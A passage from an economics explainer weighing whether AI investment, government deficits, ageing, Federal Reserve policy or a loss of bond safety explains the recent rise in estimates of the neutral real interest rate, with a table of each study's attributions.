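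These officials mostly talk about firms competing for funds. Only Barr explicitly says that households may save less because they expect to earn more. Their agreement is therefore some evidence that AI is raising demand for capital, but it is little evidence about consumption smoothing.

### Debt, ageing and other causes

Government debt is the most obvious alternative explanation. According to 凤凰网, the United States, Japan and Germany are borrowing heavily for defence, industrial policy and energy. Waller has warned that large US deficits will push r* up, while Miran has argued that other US policies, such as higher tariffs, were pushing it down.

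Christensen and Rudebusch tested the debt explanation the same way they tested AI. They listed 52 dates from 2020 to September 2025 on which investors learned something about future American deficits, including elections, votes in Congress and official estimates of what new laws would cost. r* rose from its low point by an average of 116 basis points across their four models, and 23 of those, or about a fifth, came in the three days around each fiscal date. The effect of fiscal news isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. They also think a fifth is towards the upper end of the plausible range, because their list of dates was generous.

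Rachel's model gives a similar estimate using a different method. In it, each extra percentage point of debt relative to GDP raises r* by one to two basis points. Official projections of American debt ten years ahead rose by about 20 points of GDP over the same period, which would raise r* by 20 to 40 basis points. This is probably somewhat too high, because the rule applies to advanced economies as a group and American debt is only part of their total.

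Government borrowing could also explain why American investment has stayed flat. Firms may want more capital for AI while government borrowing leaves less available to them. That would raise rates without changing total private investment, even if no household saved less because of AI.

Ageing can't explain the rise because it pushes real rates down. Workers today can expect more than twenty years of retirement, up from about seven in 1970, so they need to save more. In Rachel's model, without AI or other new forces, r* falls by about another half a percentage point over the coming decades.

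The Federal Reserve can raise yields for years by fighting inflation, as Halperin thinks it has. Such policy should have less effect on r*, which is meant to exclude temporary influences of this kind. Investors might still revise their view of r* when they hear from the Federal Reserve. Before 2020, nearly all of the long decline in Treasury yields came in the three days around each of its meetings. That pattern has not held since. Christensen and Rudebusch find that r* fell by an average of 23 basis points around meetings while rising overall.

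Rachel suggests two further explanations. One is that yields before the pandemic were too low. They were well below the model's r*, so perhaps half of their later rise was a return to normal. The other is that investors no longer see government bonds as especially safe. After inflation took off, holders of ordinary 10-year Treasuries lost 25–30% in real terms over three years. If the extra return that investors require on risky assets over safe ones fell by one percentage point, the safe rate would rise by almost as much.

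A loss of safety would affect data centres much less than the other causes would, because in Rachel's model it raises the return on safe bonds but hardly changes the return on risky investments. Inflation is a poor explanation for the rise in TIPS yields, though, because TIPS protect their owners against it.

The table shows how much of the rise each study attributes to these causes.

| Possible cause | Contribution | Study |
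|---|---|---|
| News about American deficits | +23 of 116 basis points | Christensen and Rudebusch |
| AI model releases | −28 of 116 basis points | Christensen and Rudebusch |
| Federal Reserve meetings | −23 of 116 basis points | Christensen and Rudebusch |
| All other days | About +144 of 116 basis points | Christensen and Rudebusch (by subtraction, ignoring overlaps) |
| Ageing | Lowers r* | Rachel |
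| Return to normal from unusually low yields | Perhaps half of the rise in yields, but none in r* | Rachel |

Real rates fell overall on days with any of the news that Christensen and Rudebusch listed, so the rise came entirely on other days. They acknowledge that investors may learn about AI and deficits gradually, from company results, rumours or watching others adopt the technology. Their method would miss the effect of such gradual learning, so it can't rule out AI as a cause.

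The timing is stronger evidence against AI as the cause, at least for the first part of the rise. The estimates of r* rose mainly between 2021 and 2023. The 10-year real yield had already climbed to 1.6% by the end of 2022, one month after ChatGPT's release and before the boom in data-centre spending began. Estimates of r* have also risen in many other countries, although most AI investment is in the United States, followed by Japan and the rest of Asia. American data centres could raise rates elsewhere because money moves across borders, but not before they were being built on a large scale.

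AI is a much more plausible cause of the rise in 2026, which came after Christensen and Rudebusch's data end in September 2025. The 10-year real yield rose by more than half a percentage point between mid-July and mid-November 2026 alone, and by then AI companies were borrowing on a huge scale. But the Federal Reserve was also raising rates, war had pushed up energy prices, and governments were still borrowing heavily, so the rise may have had several causes.
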